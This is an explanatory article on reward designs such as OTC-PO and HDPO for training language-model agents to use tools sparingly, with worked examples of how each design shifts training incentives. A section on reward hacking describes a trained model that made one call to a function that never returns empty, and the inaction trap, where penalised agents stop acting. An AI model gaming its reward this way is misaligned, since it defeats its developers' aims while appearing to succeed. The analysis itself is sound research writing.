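# Training AI agents to use tools sparingly, and what happens when the reward measures the wrong cost

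## What a tool call costs and how training can charge for it

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model can act as well as write. The model only produces text, but software around it scans that text for requests in an agreed format, carries them out (a web search, a run of some code, a question to another model) and returns the results. Each request is a tool call. Agents need tool calls for anything the model cannot do from memory, such as reading a company's files or checking that a program passes its tests. But every call takes time, money and computation, and agents commonly make more calls than a task requires.

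Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring rule called the reward grades each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To make agents use tools more sparingly, developers can add an efficiency term, a part of the reward that depends on what the attempt cost. Some agents trained this way do the same work with fewer calls, but others stop using tools they need.

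### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, the short fragments of text that a model processes, and the model generates more tokens in reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the software executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. Otherwise, the reply is the final answer and the loop ends. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, works the same way. *The Coding Harness Behind GitHub Copilot in VS Code* (Kasper, 2026) adds that the software rebuilds the prompt in every round, with all tool results so far, and limits the number of calls.

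This rebuilding makes long runs expensive. The prompt has to contain the whole history, so the result of an early call goes through the model again in every later round. Suppose the initial prompt has 5,000 tokens and each round adds 2,000, for the call and its result together. An agent that makes *n* calls queries the model *n* + 1 times, and its input adds up to

(*n* + 1) × 5,000 + 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens.

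Ten calls use 165,000 input tokens, and twenty use 525,000. Doubling the calls more than triples the input because the second part of the sum grows with the square of *n*.

Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. When a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the previous one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation, and the work of running the model then grows linearly, according to Bolin. Providers still charge for cached tokens, but at a discount. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of methods for shortening an agent's prompt, prices them at a tenth of the normal input rate. At that rate, the ten-call run costs as much as 39,000 fresh tokens and the twenty-call run as much as 93,000, which is still more than double. A run can also lose the discount. For example, if the list of available tools changes mid-conversation, the beginning of the prompt no longer matches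 and the model has to process the history again.

On real tasks, this repeated reading is the largest cost. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 software-repair problems. The agents used roughly a thousand times as many tokens as a model needs to answer a single coding question or chat about one, and most of those tokens were input. In a closer analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest item in dollars at every stage of the work, although a generated token costs dozens of times as much as a cached one. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports a similar pattern in agents that repair bugs spread over several places in a program, with cached tokens making up 96% of the input. Newer models may well make fewer calls, but the loop itself causes the accumulation, so it affects any model run this way.

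### Calls that add nothing

Some of this expense is tool overuse, meaning calls that do not improve the result. A very small test at Microsoft isolates it. For six months, the team behind the VS Code editor began every benchmark run with the one-line task of adding the word HELLO to a file called HELLO.txt. VS Code's *What 50,000 Runs of a 5-Line Eval Taught Us* (2026) covers 50,974 runs by 30 anonymized models. The prompt states that the workspace is empty, so the model needs only a single call to create the file, which takes about 50 output tokens.

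One model took this direct path in every successful run, and five never did. The least efficient model averaged 3,676 output tokens, about 74 times the minimum, to write a five-letter file. It was a "mini" model, so size does not explain the waste. Models listed the contents of the empty folder, searched it, drew up checklists or narrated their reasoning at length. Every model passed most of the time, so pass rates alone would have shown almost none of this. The test measures whether a model scales its effort down when the task is trivial, and the team cautions that planning and exploration can prevent serious mistakes on long tasks.

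The evidence is less clear for longer tasks. Bai and colleagues ranked an agent's four runs on each problem by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, while the most expensive runs contained many more repeated views and edits of the same file. This pattern is consistent with tool overuse, but a run that goes wrong early also takes longer, so some of the extra calls are probably a result of failure rather than its cause.

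Reinforcement learning with the usual reward does little to discourage any of this. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model without tools, rewarding it for correct final answers and for keeping to a prescribed format. The correctness reward is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final result is right. Applied to an agent, it gives a rollout (one complete attempt, from the prompt to the final answer) that ends in a correct answer a score of 1, whether the agent made one tool call or nine.

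In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained like this come to call tools by default, even running Python for elementary arithmetic. In their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, solved 90.2% of a set of grade-school word problems without tools. After standard reinforcement learning with tools available, it solved 90.8% and made 1.08 calls per problem.

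### From reward to behaviour

How a charge for calls works out depends on what the training algorithm does with the reward. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares rollouts with one another. The model attempts the same task several times (Guo and colleagues used 16 attempts), each attempt *i* receives a reward *r*ᵢ, and the algorithm computes the attempt's group-relative advantage:

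*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes a rollout's text more likely if the rollout's advantage is positive and less likely if the advantage is negative. When all rollouts in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

The simplest efficiency term is an additive penalty, which the developer subtracts from the outcome reward whether or not the answer is correct. With a penalty of 0.1 per call, four failed rollouts that made 0, 1, 2 and 3 calls receive rewards of 0, −0.1, −0.2 and −0.3. These rewards have a mean of −0.15 and a standard deviation of about 0.112. The table compares them with the rewards for a group in which all four rollouts succeed.

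| Tool calls | Reward if all four fail | Reward if all four succeed | Advantage in either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.7 | −1.34 |

On the task that the model always solves, the calls were unnecessary, so it should learn to make fewer. On the task that it cannot solve, the same advantages train it to avoid tools that it may need in order to succeed at all. If two of the four rollouts had succeeded and there were no penalty, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so the model learns to call less on a task it cannot solve about as strongly as it would learn to be right on one it can. Lowering the penalty per call does not help. At 0.01 per call, the differences between rewards and their standard deviation both shrink tenfold, so the advantages stay the same.

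Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, give a general account of this. If the reward is an outcome *O* plus a second term Φ with weight β, its variance within a group is

Var(*O*) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(*O*, Φ).

When every rollout fails, *O* is constant, the first and last parts vanish, and all learning comes from Φ. If Φ is a penalty, the easiest way to avoid it is to stop acting, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. In their experiments, training on a penalty with no outcome reward drove task success to zero with every random seed. That set-up is extreme, but on long, hard tasks every rollout fails in most groups early in training, and in those groups an ordinary mixed reward acts like a pure penalty. This can lead to call-count collapse, in which the model stops making tool calls altogether.

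A penalty can reduce bad tool calls without making the agent less successful. Li and Shi also penalised destructive shell commands, such as deleting a file tree, while keeping the outcome reward. Violations fell from 3.71 per episode to 0.66, success stayed about the same (and low, around 10%), and the agent issued about three times as many productive commands as before. Their penalty applied to actions that a fixed rule can identify as bad, whereas a flat penalty per call applies to useful calls as well as useless ones.

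One possible fix is to skip the division by the standard deviation. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the division inflates advantages where rewards barely differ. Without it, though, questions on which only a few attempts succeed count for less, and those may be the most informative. *RoboHarness-RL* (2026), a method for training robot controllers, drops the division and discards any group whose rewards span less than 0.05. The rewards in the table's all-fail group span 0.3, so the group would pass that filter, but without the division its advantages would be 0.15 and 0.05 instead of 1.34 and 0.45.

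*RoboHarness-RL* also caps its penalty for a robot controller that keeps querying without acting. The cap is half the reward for success, so a success always scores higher than a failure. An uncapped penalty per call doesn't guarantee this. At 0.1 per call, a correct answer after eleven calls scores −0.1, which is worse than giving up at once.

A multiplicative reward is another way to avoid the all-fail problem. It multiplies the outcome reward by an efficiency factor, usually between 0 and 1. OTC-PO, for example, does this to favour the correct answer that took the fewest calls. If failure scores zero, a failed rollout gets zero however many calls it made, so using fewer calls raises the reward only for correct answers.

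Chen and colleagues go a step further and relax the charge on difficult tasks. Their reward is

[*d* + (1 − *d*) × ε] × outcome,

where *d* is the share of rollouts that failed and ε falls below 1 as a rollout makes more calls than the leanest correct one. Suppose a wasteful rollout has ε = 0.8. If 12 of 16 rollouts were correct, it loses 15% of its reward; if only 4 were correct, it loses 5%. The method also forces at least two rollouts in each group to do without tools, because otherwise training might never contain evidence that the task was solvable without them.

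On knowledge questions, the method averaged 2.08 calls, compared with 2.87 for plain GRPO on the same 7-billion-parameter model, while the accuracy score (F1, which gives partial credit) rose from 46.8 to 51.6. On mathematics, calls did not fall (0.96 with GRPO, 0.99 with the method). The method also changes how training weights individual tokens, so the gain cannot be attributed to the reward alone. A rollout with faulty formatting scores −1, and multiplying −1 by a factor below 1 brings it closer to zero. As a result, in a group where some rollouts succeed, a malformed rollout with many calls does slightly better than one with few.

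### What to charge for

All these examples penalize each tool call. A developer can instead penalize measured resource use, meaning the tokens, elapsed time or money that the system records. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) approximates an agent's total cost as the cost of its tokens plus the cost of tools, memory and retries. Each measure captures a different part of that total.

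Tool calls are the easiest thing to count, but a fixed penalty per call is the same whether the tool returns one line or a 50,000-token document. It also leaves out what the model writes between calls. In VS Code's file-creation test, one model took the direct, single-call path in 73% of its successful runs and averaged between 400 and 1,000 output tokens, while another never took that path and averaged fewer than 150.

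A developer who charges for tokens has to decide which tokens to count. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a comparison of coding agents across programming languages, reports output tokens as its main measure, on the ground that input is much cheaper to process. But in the bills that Bai and colleagues analysed, cached input was the largest item, even though it is cheap. A lower token count also doesn't guarantee a lower bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of the tokens in tool results raised the billed cost by 6.8%, because the agent took extra turns to work out what was missing and read it again.

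A waiting user notices elapsed time, which also accounts for slow tools that use few tokens. But it varies with server load. Money puts everything into one unit but ties the reward to a provider's price list, which is why *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* gives no dollar figures.

Developers want the same quality of work for less, and each of the four measures is a proxy for that aim, a quantity they reward because it is easy to measure and usually improves along with the aim. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects the risk of rewarding a proxy to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The proxy and the aim improve together under weak optimization pressure, but stronger pressure leads to behavior that improves the proxy without serving the aim.

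Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward while defeating the reward's purpose. Anthropic, which calls this specification gaming, gives the example of an older program that was trained on a boat-racing video game and collected points along the course instead of finishing the race.

*Peak-Then-Collapse and the Four Interface Channels of Knowledge-Graph Tool Use* (2026) tested seven rewards for training a model to answer questions using a database of linked facts. One reward gave credit for steps that a program could verify. The model trained on it made exactly one call per question, always to the only function that never returns an empty result, and answered 32.5% of the questions correctly. When it had 16 attempts at each question, the share it solved was 0.4 percentage points lower with the tools than without them. A penalty on the number of calls would have done little to discourage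 this behavior, because the model was already making only one call per question.

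## Rewarding the correct answer that took the fewest calls (OTC-PO)

OTC-PO (Optimal Tool Call-controlled Policy Optimization) was the first widely used method for training a model to call tools sparingly. Wang, Qian and colleagues introduced it in *OTC* in April 2025. It multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a score for tool use, so only correct answers earn anything for making fewer calls. Developers can add it to an existing training program by changing a few lines.

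OTC-PO assumes that for each question, each model needs some minimum number of calls, *n*, to reach the correct answer. This number differs between models because one may remember a fact that another has to look up. Nobody knows *n* in advance, so the method estimates it as the fewest calls in any correct rollout seen so far in training for that question. The estimate drops whenever the model later reaches a correct answer with fewer calls.

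The estimate can be too high or too low. If every correct rollout so far made three searches, *n* is 3 and three searches earn full marks, even if one would have been enough. Fang and Sun (2026) raise this objection in *AdaTIR*, which presents a later method with the same aim. A lucky guess makes the estimate too low. On a yes-or-no question, a model that guesses will soon be right without searching, which sets *n* to 0. From then on, a rollout that looks the answer up earns less than full marks.

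Wang and colleagues also treat every call above *n* as unnecessary. But a second search that confirms the first can make a model more reliable across many questions. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, tested how well counts identify waste. Its score combines excess tool calls with excess turns of conversation, weighted to match annotators' preferences between pairs of runs. The score agreed with the annotators on 90.6% of 53 pairs that differed in turns, but on half of 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, no better than chance. Some of the extra calls were avoidable, while others checked that a plan was feasible.

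### The two formulas

OTC-PO has one version for GRPO and one for proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that compares a rollout's reward with a prediction from a second model. A PPO update has only one attempt per question, so the PPO version does without *n* and uses only the number of calls made, *m*:

factor = cos(π*m* / (2*m* + *c*)).

The constant *c* controls how quickly the factor falls. Wang and colleagues set it to the maximum number of calls allowed, which was 4 in their search experiments. The factor for a correct answer is then cos(0) = 1 with no calls, cos(π/6) ≈ 0.87 with one call and cos(π/3) = 0.50 with four calls. The angle stays below π/2, so the factor never reaches zero and a correct answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

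The GRPO version uses the same formula when *n* = 0. When *n* is at least 1, it first computes *f* = 2*nm*/(*m* + *n*) and then takes sin(π*f*/2*n*), which simplifies to

factor = sin(π*m* / (*m* + *n*)).

The table gives the reward for a correct answer. Some cells are empty because a correct answer with fewer than *n* calls would lower *n*.

| Calls made (*m*) | *n* = 0 (*c* = 4) | *n* = 1 | *n* = 2 |
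|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

Four calls earn a reward of 0.87 on a question that needs two, but only 0.50 on a question that needs none. The PPO version gives 0.50 in both cases, so it always favours fewer calls, even on questions that the model can't answer without several.

GRPO can magnify these small discounts, as it does small additive penalties. Suppose all four rollouts on a question are correct, three with one search and one with two. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.87, which gives advantages of +0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the last. Under a plain outcome reward, a wrong answer among three correct ones also gets −1.73. Training therefore discourages the extra search as strongly as it would a wrong answer.

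Fang and Sun call this sign reversal, because a correct answer ends up with a negative advantage. They measured its effect on AIME 2025, a set of 30 questions from an American high-school mathematics contest, using their own reward, which penalizes calls only when the answer is correct and the question isn't among the hardest. Training on this reward cut calls from 0.97 per question to 0.27 and accuracy from 26.7% to 20.0%, a difference of only two questions. Training also became unstable after about 1,100 steps. When they limited how far the penalty could move the advantage, calls fell only to 0.70 and accuracy stayed at 26.7%.

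### Why the factor multiplies the outcome

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the factor to the outcome reward. They found that the model then got more reward for making fewer calls, even when its answer was wrong. They report this in a footnote without figures, but their formula shows how it can happen.

Suppose the model can't answer a question from memory but can answer it with probability *p* after four searches, and *c* = 4. If the outcome and economy rewards are added, giving up at once earns 0 for the outcome and 1 for economy. Searching four times earns *p* + 0.50 on average, so searching is better only if the model succeeds more than half the time. If the rewards are multiplied, giving up earns 0 and searching earns 0.50 × *p* on average, so searching is better however small the chance of success.

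This protection depends on wrong answers scoring zero. If the outcome reward also gives points for correct formatting, a well-formatted wrong answer gets a positive score, which the factor multiplies. In the PPO version, that answer earns twice as much with no calls as with four. Wang and colleagues accept this because fewer calls use fewer resources, especially when the answer is wrong, and because correct answers still earn much more. This is still a weaker form of the incentive they observed with addition.

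They also argue that multiplication preserves accuracy, relying on a proof from earlier work on shortening a model's reasoning. The proof concludes that the ideal model has an accuracy of 1, so it applies to a model that can answer every question. For weaker models, the reward can favour the less accurate option. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time from memory and 45% of the time after one search. With the PPO formula, answering from memory earns 0.40 on average and searching earns 0.45 × 0.87 = 0.39. The model would learn to skip the search and lose five percentage points of accuracy.

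### Results with a search engine

The baseline for the search experiments was *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). *Search-R1* trained models to answer factual questions with a search tool that returns three passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. It does not penalize searches, and the prompt allows any number of them. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model learned to search more.

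Wang and colleagues re-ran this baseline and trained the same Qwen2.5 models with OTC-PO, allowing up to four calls. The table shows accuracy, with average calls per question in brackets, on two question sets. Natural Questions has mostly simple factual questions, and HotpotQA's questions require combining facts.

| Model and training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, Search-R1 (PPO) | 0.449 (3.28) | 0.380 (3.74) |
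| 7B, OTC-PPO | 0.446 (1.04) | 0.383 (1.46) |
| 7B, OTC-GRPO | 0.444 (0.99) | 0.366 (1.01) |
| 3B, Search-R1 (PPO) | 0.403 (1.74) | 0.279 (1.72) |
| 3B, OTC-PPO | 0.355 (1.01) | 0.260 (1.03) |
| 3B, OTC-GRPO | 0.444 (1.01) | 0.365 (1.39) |

OTC-PPO cut the 7B model's searches on Natural Questions by more than two thirds, while accuracy fell by 0.3 points, or about 11 of 3,610 questions. On five question sets it had not trained on, the model made about half to two thirds fewer searches and was slightly more accurate on every set.

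The 3B model did worse with OTC-PPO. Its accuracy on Natural Questions fell by 4.8 points, or about 170 questions, and it was no better than the baseline on any of the other six sets. In their survey of efficient agents, Yang and colleagues describe OTC-PO as reducing redundant calls without sacrificing correctness, which does not hold for this model.

OTC-GRPO, by contrast, made the 3B model more accurate than its baseline on all seven sets. But that baseline used PPO, so the comparison changes the algorithm as well as the reward. In the original experiments by Jin and colleagues, switching the 3B model from PPO to GRPO with no efficiency term raised accuracy by 1.5 points on Natural Questions and 1.3 on HotpotQA. The gains with OTC-GRPO were larger (4.1 and 8.6 points), so the change of algorithm alone probably doesn't explain them.

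Total accuracy also doesn't show how many individual answers changed. On 6.45% of the questions in Natural Questions, the 7B model trained with OTC-PPO used fewer searches than Search-R1 and was right where Search-R1 was wrong. Since its total accuracy was 0.3 points lower, it must have been wrong where Search-R1 was right on at least 6.75% of all the questions. For the 3B model, the corresponding figures were 4.6% and at least 9.4%.

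### How much of the saving comes from the reward

The 7B baseline was easy to improve on because it searched at almost every opportunity. Across the seven question sets, it averaged between 3.3 and 4.3 searches per question, with a nominal limit of four. In one example, when asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers, Search-R1 looked up Verdi, then Thomas, and then the whole question. OTC-PPO searched once for both names, and OTC-GRPO answered from memory.

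Other runs of Search-R1 make far fewer unnecessary searches. When Fang and Sun trained the 3B model with GRPO for 200 steps, without penalizing searches, it averaged 1.00 search per question. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 0.391, close to the 0.403 that Wang and colleagues measured with 1.74 searches. When Fang and Sun added their own efficiency term, the average fell only to 0.95. OTC-PO would have saved almost no searches compared with a baseline like this.

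Wang and colleagues also changed the prompt, replacing permission to search without limit with an instruction to make every search count. This may account for some of the reduction. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that the wording of the system prompt, or even the random seed, can change tool-calling results substantially.

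OTC-PO's own results show similar sensitivity. A constant, α, multiplies the whole reward, so changing it doesn't affect how rollouts rank against each other. Yet raising α from 1 to 2 cut the 7B model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 0.446 to 0.354 and increased its searches from 1.04 to 1.57. At α = 3, accuracy was 0.389. Wang and colleagues attribute this to larger swings in the reward, which make learning harder. If rescaling alone can lower accuracy by nine points, a difference of 0.3 points between two training runs is weak evidence about which reward is better.

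The baseline's accuracy varies too. Jin and colleagues published 7B scores of 0.480 on Natural Questions and 0.433 on HotpotQA, several points above the re-run. OTC-PPO would be 3.4 and 5.0 points less accurate than those published scores. Wang and colleagues repeated the training because the two set-ups allow different numbers of calls, but the claim of equal accuracy depends on using their re-run.

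It is also unclear how well the models learned to match the number of searches to the question. The 3B model with OTC-PPO averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches on all seven sets, close to a fixed rule of one search per question, even though four of the sets require combining facts. The 7B model did adapt, averaging about 1.1 searches on the simpler sets and between 1.5 and 1.9 on the others.

Wang and colleagues take the larger savings at 7B as a sign that the method will work well with bigger models, but they are extrapolating a long way from two small models.

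### Results with a code interpreter

For code, the baseline was *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025), which trained models to solve competition mathematics by writing Python programs and reading the output. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1. An average training step took 118 seconds without code, 237 with one call allowed per problem and 288 with two, so Li and colleagues set the default limit to one. They also tried subtracting 0.5 when a program failed to run, but this did not improve accuracy, possibly because it taught the model to write overly simple programs.

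Wang and colleagues raised the limit to three calls and compared ToRL with OTC-GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On AIME 2024, ToRL reached 26.7% accuracy with 2.0 calls per question, while OTC-GRPO reached 20.0% with 0.6. On AIME 2025, ToRL reached 23.3% with 2.3 calls, and OTC-GRPO reached 17.5% with 1.3. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

Each AIME set has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points and the drop on AIME 2024 is two questions. Fang and Sun quote different OTC-PO figures for AIME 2025, where accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a loss of one question, as calls fell from 2.3 to 1.1. These samples are too small to establish whether OTC-PO makes a model worse at mathematics, but they do show a large drop in calls.

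A fixed limit may work just as well. Li and colleagues' 1.5B model scored 26.7% on both AIME sets with at most one call per problem and no efficiency term. Fang and Sun repeated this and got the same scores, averaging 0.90 and 0.97 calls per question. The capped model was at least as accurate as the one allowed three calls, and on AIME 2025 it used fewer calls than OTC-GRPO.

### Tool productivity

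Wang and colleagues combine accuracy and calls in one number, tool productivity, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. OTC-PO looks very good by this measure. On HotpotQA, for example, OTC-GRPO raised the 7B model's productivity by 256.9%, although its accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

The measure rises whenever the number of calls falls faster than the number of correct answers, even if accuracy drops sharply. The table rescales two of the results to 1,000 questions. Bamboogle is a set of 64 questions that require combining facts.

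| Model and question set | Training | Correct | Calls | Tool productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, Natural Questions | Search-R1 | 403 | 1,738 | 0.23 |
| 3B, Natural Questions | OTC-PPO | 355 | 1,010 | 0.35 |
| 7B, Bamboogle | Search-R1 | 375 | 3,641 | 0.10 |
| 7B, Bamboogle | OTC-GRPO | 250 | 781 | 0.32 |

On Natural Questions, the 3B model's productivity rose by half, but it got 48 more answers wrong. On Bamboogle, the 7B model's productivity tripled, but it answered a third fewer questions correctly.

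Tool productivity is undefined for a model that makes no calls, because the formula divides by zero, and it becomes very large for a model that makes almost none. Jin and colleagues also trained a 7B model without search, which answered 29.7% of Natural Questions correctly. If such a model searched on one question in a hundred and its accuracy stayed the same, its productivity would be 0.297 / 0.01 = 29.7. That is 66 times the figure for OTC-GRPO, even though the model would give a third fewer correct answers. A developer who selected models by tool productivity would therefore choose one that hardly used its tools.

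The number of calls saved per lost answer is a more useful measure. The 3B model made 728 fewer searches per 1,000 questions and lost 48 correct answers, so it saved about 15 searches for each additional mistake. Whether that is a good trade depends on what a search costs and how much harm a wrong answer does, and tool productivity includes neither.

### Whether fewer calls build internal reasoning

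Wang and colleagues also claim that heavy tool use limits a model's own reasoning and that OTC-PO develops that reasoning. They call the problem cognitive offloading, a term from psychology. As *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (2026) explains, Risko and Gilbert defined it in 2016 as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, for example by writing down a list.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews research finding that people who offload mental work tend to do better on the task at hand, but their unaided memory and skill tend to weaken. But two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. So the human evidence doesn't establish that tools generally weaken reasoning, and a language model may learn differently from people.

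Wang and colleagues observe that the 7B baseline searched about twice as often as the 3B one, and conclude that larger models rely too much on tools unless training penalizes them for it. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and tool use can also fall without a penalty. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), which trained a model to use image-processing tools, calls dropped from 0.63 per example to between 0.10 and 0.12 within about 300 steps, apparently without an explicit penalty.

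Fewer searches don't by themselves show better reasoning either. The model trained with OTC-GRPO answered the question about Verdi and Thomas by recalling two facts it had already learned. The same probably happened on TriviaQA, another set of factual questions, where the 7B model averaged 0.43 searches and matched the baseline's accuracy of about 60%. The 7B model that Jin and colleagues trained without search already scored 53.9% there. OTC-GRPO seems to have taught the model to rely on its memory more often, which is useful but not a new ability.

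Fewer calls can also raise accuracy because tools sometimes return misleading results. *$R^2$* (2026) trained a model to avoid redundant calls to visual tools and sorted the test questions by whether the tool helped. On questions where the tool was harmful, calls fell by 25% and accuracy rose by 13.9 points. On questions that didn't depend on the tool, accuracy barely changed (-0.2 points). If the model had become better at reasoning in general, its accuracy should have risen on those questions too.

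*Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison of training with and without a penalty for redundant tools, using genomics questions. The penalty reduced the average number of tools per question from 2.19 to 1.19. Peak accuracy was 51.2% with the penalty and 49.2% without it, a modest difference between two separate training runs, so the main benefit was the reduction in tool use.

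A direct way to test reasoning is to take the tools away. Fang and Sun did this with models trained on mathematics, using their own method rather than OTC-PO. On AIME 2024 without tools, the model trained to economize scored 4.8 points higher than the one trained only for correct answers. This is the best evidence for the claim, but it has at least two explanations. The economizing model had solved many more problems without code during training, so it had more practice at what the test required. The other model had learned to depend on code and received an error message each time it tried to run any during the test, so it may have reasoned just as well but performed worse because of the errors. A third model, trained on the same problems without any tools, would help separate these explanations.

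## Scoring accuracy and economy separately (HDPO)

OTC-PO combines accuracy and economy into a single reward before GRPO compares the rollouts. In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that the two should be combined later. Their method, Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO), compares the rollouts twice, once on accuracy and once on economy, and combines the results only when it updates the model. They used it to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can run Python code, search the web for text or search for a matching image.

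HDPO still measures economy by the number of tool calls, so cropping an image counts as much as a web search. Yan and colleagues want fewer calls mainly because the agent has to wait for each one, but their reward doesn't measure time.

### What goes wrong in a merged score

The reward that Yan and colleagues criticize is a weighted sum, accuracy + α × economy. With this reward, GRPO's formula for the advantage becomes

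*A* = (*a* + α*e*) / √(σₐ² + 2α Cov + α²σₑ²).

Here *a* and *e* are the rollout's accuracy and economy rewards minus their group averages, σₐ and σₑ are the standard deviations of the two rewards, and Cov is their covariance. When α is small, the denominator is close to σₐ, so the advantage is roughly *a*/σₐ plus a small term proportional to α. Economy therefore hardly affects what the model learns.

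Suppose a group has two correct and two wrong rollouts, and the economy reward is 1/(*T* + 1) for *T* calls.

| Rollout | Economy reward | Advantage, α = 0.1 | Advantage, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1 call | 0.50 | +1.02 | +0.82 |
| Correct, 3 calls | 0.25 | +0.97 | 0.00 |
| Wrong, 0 calls | 1.00 | −0.92 | +0.82 |
| Wrong, 3 calls | 0.25 | −1.08 | −1.63 |

With the small weight, two extra calls cost a correct answer only 0.05. With the large weight, training encourages a wrong answer without calls as strongly as a correct answer with one call, and it gives no encouragement at all to the correct answer that took three. A model trained like this would learn to skip calls that it needs. (A multiplicative reward such as OTC-PO's avoids this.)

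The small penalty has little effect only when accuracy varies within the group. If every rollout is correct, even a tiny penalty produces full-sized advantages, just as a flat penalty per call does. The same α is therefore too weak in some groups and very strong in others, and no single value suits both.

### Two comparisons instead of one

HDPO gives each rollout an accuracy reward of 0.9 if another language model judges the answer correct, plus 0.1 for correct formatting. It then computes the usual group-relative advantage from this reward, using all the rollouts.

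The economy reward is 1/(*T* + 1) for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one. HDPO computes a separate advantage from it, using only the mean and standard deviation of the correct rollouts' economy rewards. The economy advantage is zero for wrong rollouts and for every rollout in a group with fewer than two correct answers.

Including the wrong rollouts would pull down the average, because their economy scores are zero. In the example, the correct answer with three calls would then get an economy advantage of +0.30, which would reward wasteful tool use. When it is compared only with the other correct answer, its advantage is −1.

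Finally, HDPO computes a training loss from each advantage and adds the two losses, with a weight of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for economy. Apart from a limit on how far each update can move the model, this is equivalent to adding the weighted advantages. If all four rollouts in the example are correctly formatted, the totals are +1.15 and +0.85 for the correct answers and −1 for both wrong ones. The two extra calls now lower a correct answer's total by 0.30, and avoiding tools doesn't raise the total for a wrong answer.

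The separation also limits the penalty when every rollout is correct. When three answers used one search and a fourth used two, OTC-PO gave the fourth an advantage of −1.73. HDPO multiplies the same −1.73 by 0.15, which leaves −0.26.

The two goals can still interfere with each other, although Yan and colleagues say that this method entirely eliminates interference. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are correct, 14 of them with one call and one with two. The two-call answer gets +0.26 for accuracy and −0.56 for economy, so training discourages it even though it is correct. It still ranks far above the wrong answer, as correct answers always do with 16 equally well-formatted rollouts and an economy weight of 0.15.

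HDPO also ignores the size of a saving when there are only two correct answers to compare. The economy advantages are +1 and −1 whether the answers took 0 and 1 tool calls or 9 and 10. If one answer was a lucky guess made without tools, the properly researched answer gets the −1.

### Why accuracy comes first

Early in training, the model rarely succeeds, so most groups contain fewer than two correct answers and the economy term is inactive in them. At a success rate of 2%, only about 4% of groups of 16 would have the two correct answers needed for a comparison. As the model improves, more groups qualify. Yan and colleagues call this an implicit curriculum, in which the model learns first to be correct and then to be efficient, without the developer scheduling the change.

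The balance keeps shifting as more rollouts are correct. When 2 of 16 are correct, each correct rollout has an accuracy advantage of 2.65, much larger than an economy term of ±0.15. When 15 are correct, that advantage is only 0.26, and when all 16 are correct, only economy is left to learn.

Without such an order, a model's accuracy can fall as it learns to be brief. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. When wrong answers could also earn the length reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to be brief within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. When only correct answers could earn it, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy dipped only slightly before recovering.

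The curriculum probably played a smaller part in training Metis. Yan and colleagues kept only prompts that had produced both successes and failures in eight trial attempts. At a success rate of one in eight, about 61% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least two correct answers, so the economy term was probably active from the start on many prompts.

### How Metis performed

Metis started from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts images. Yan and colleagues first gave it supervised training, in which a model imitates worked examples, and then trained it with HDPO on about 5,000 prompts. The prompts covered visual perception (45%), search (36%), and mathematics and general reasoning (19%).

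Metis scored 91.1% on V* Bench, a set of questions about small details in large images, compared with 86.4% for the original model. On reasoning questions about scientific charts (CharXiv), it scored 54.1% against 46.3%. Its average on five mathematics and logic benchmarks increased from 59.4% to 66.9%, but most of that gain came from WeMath, which rose from 38.8% to 65.2%. The other four gained an average of 2.8 points.

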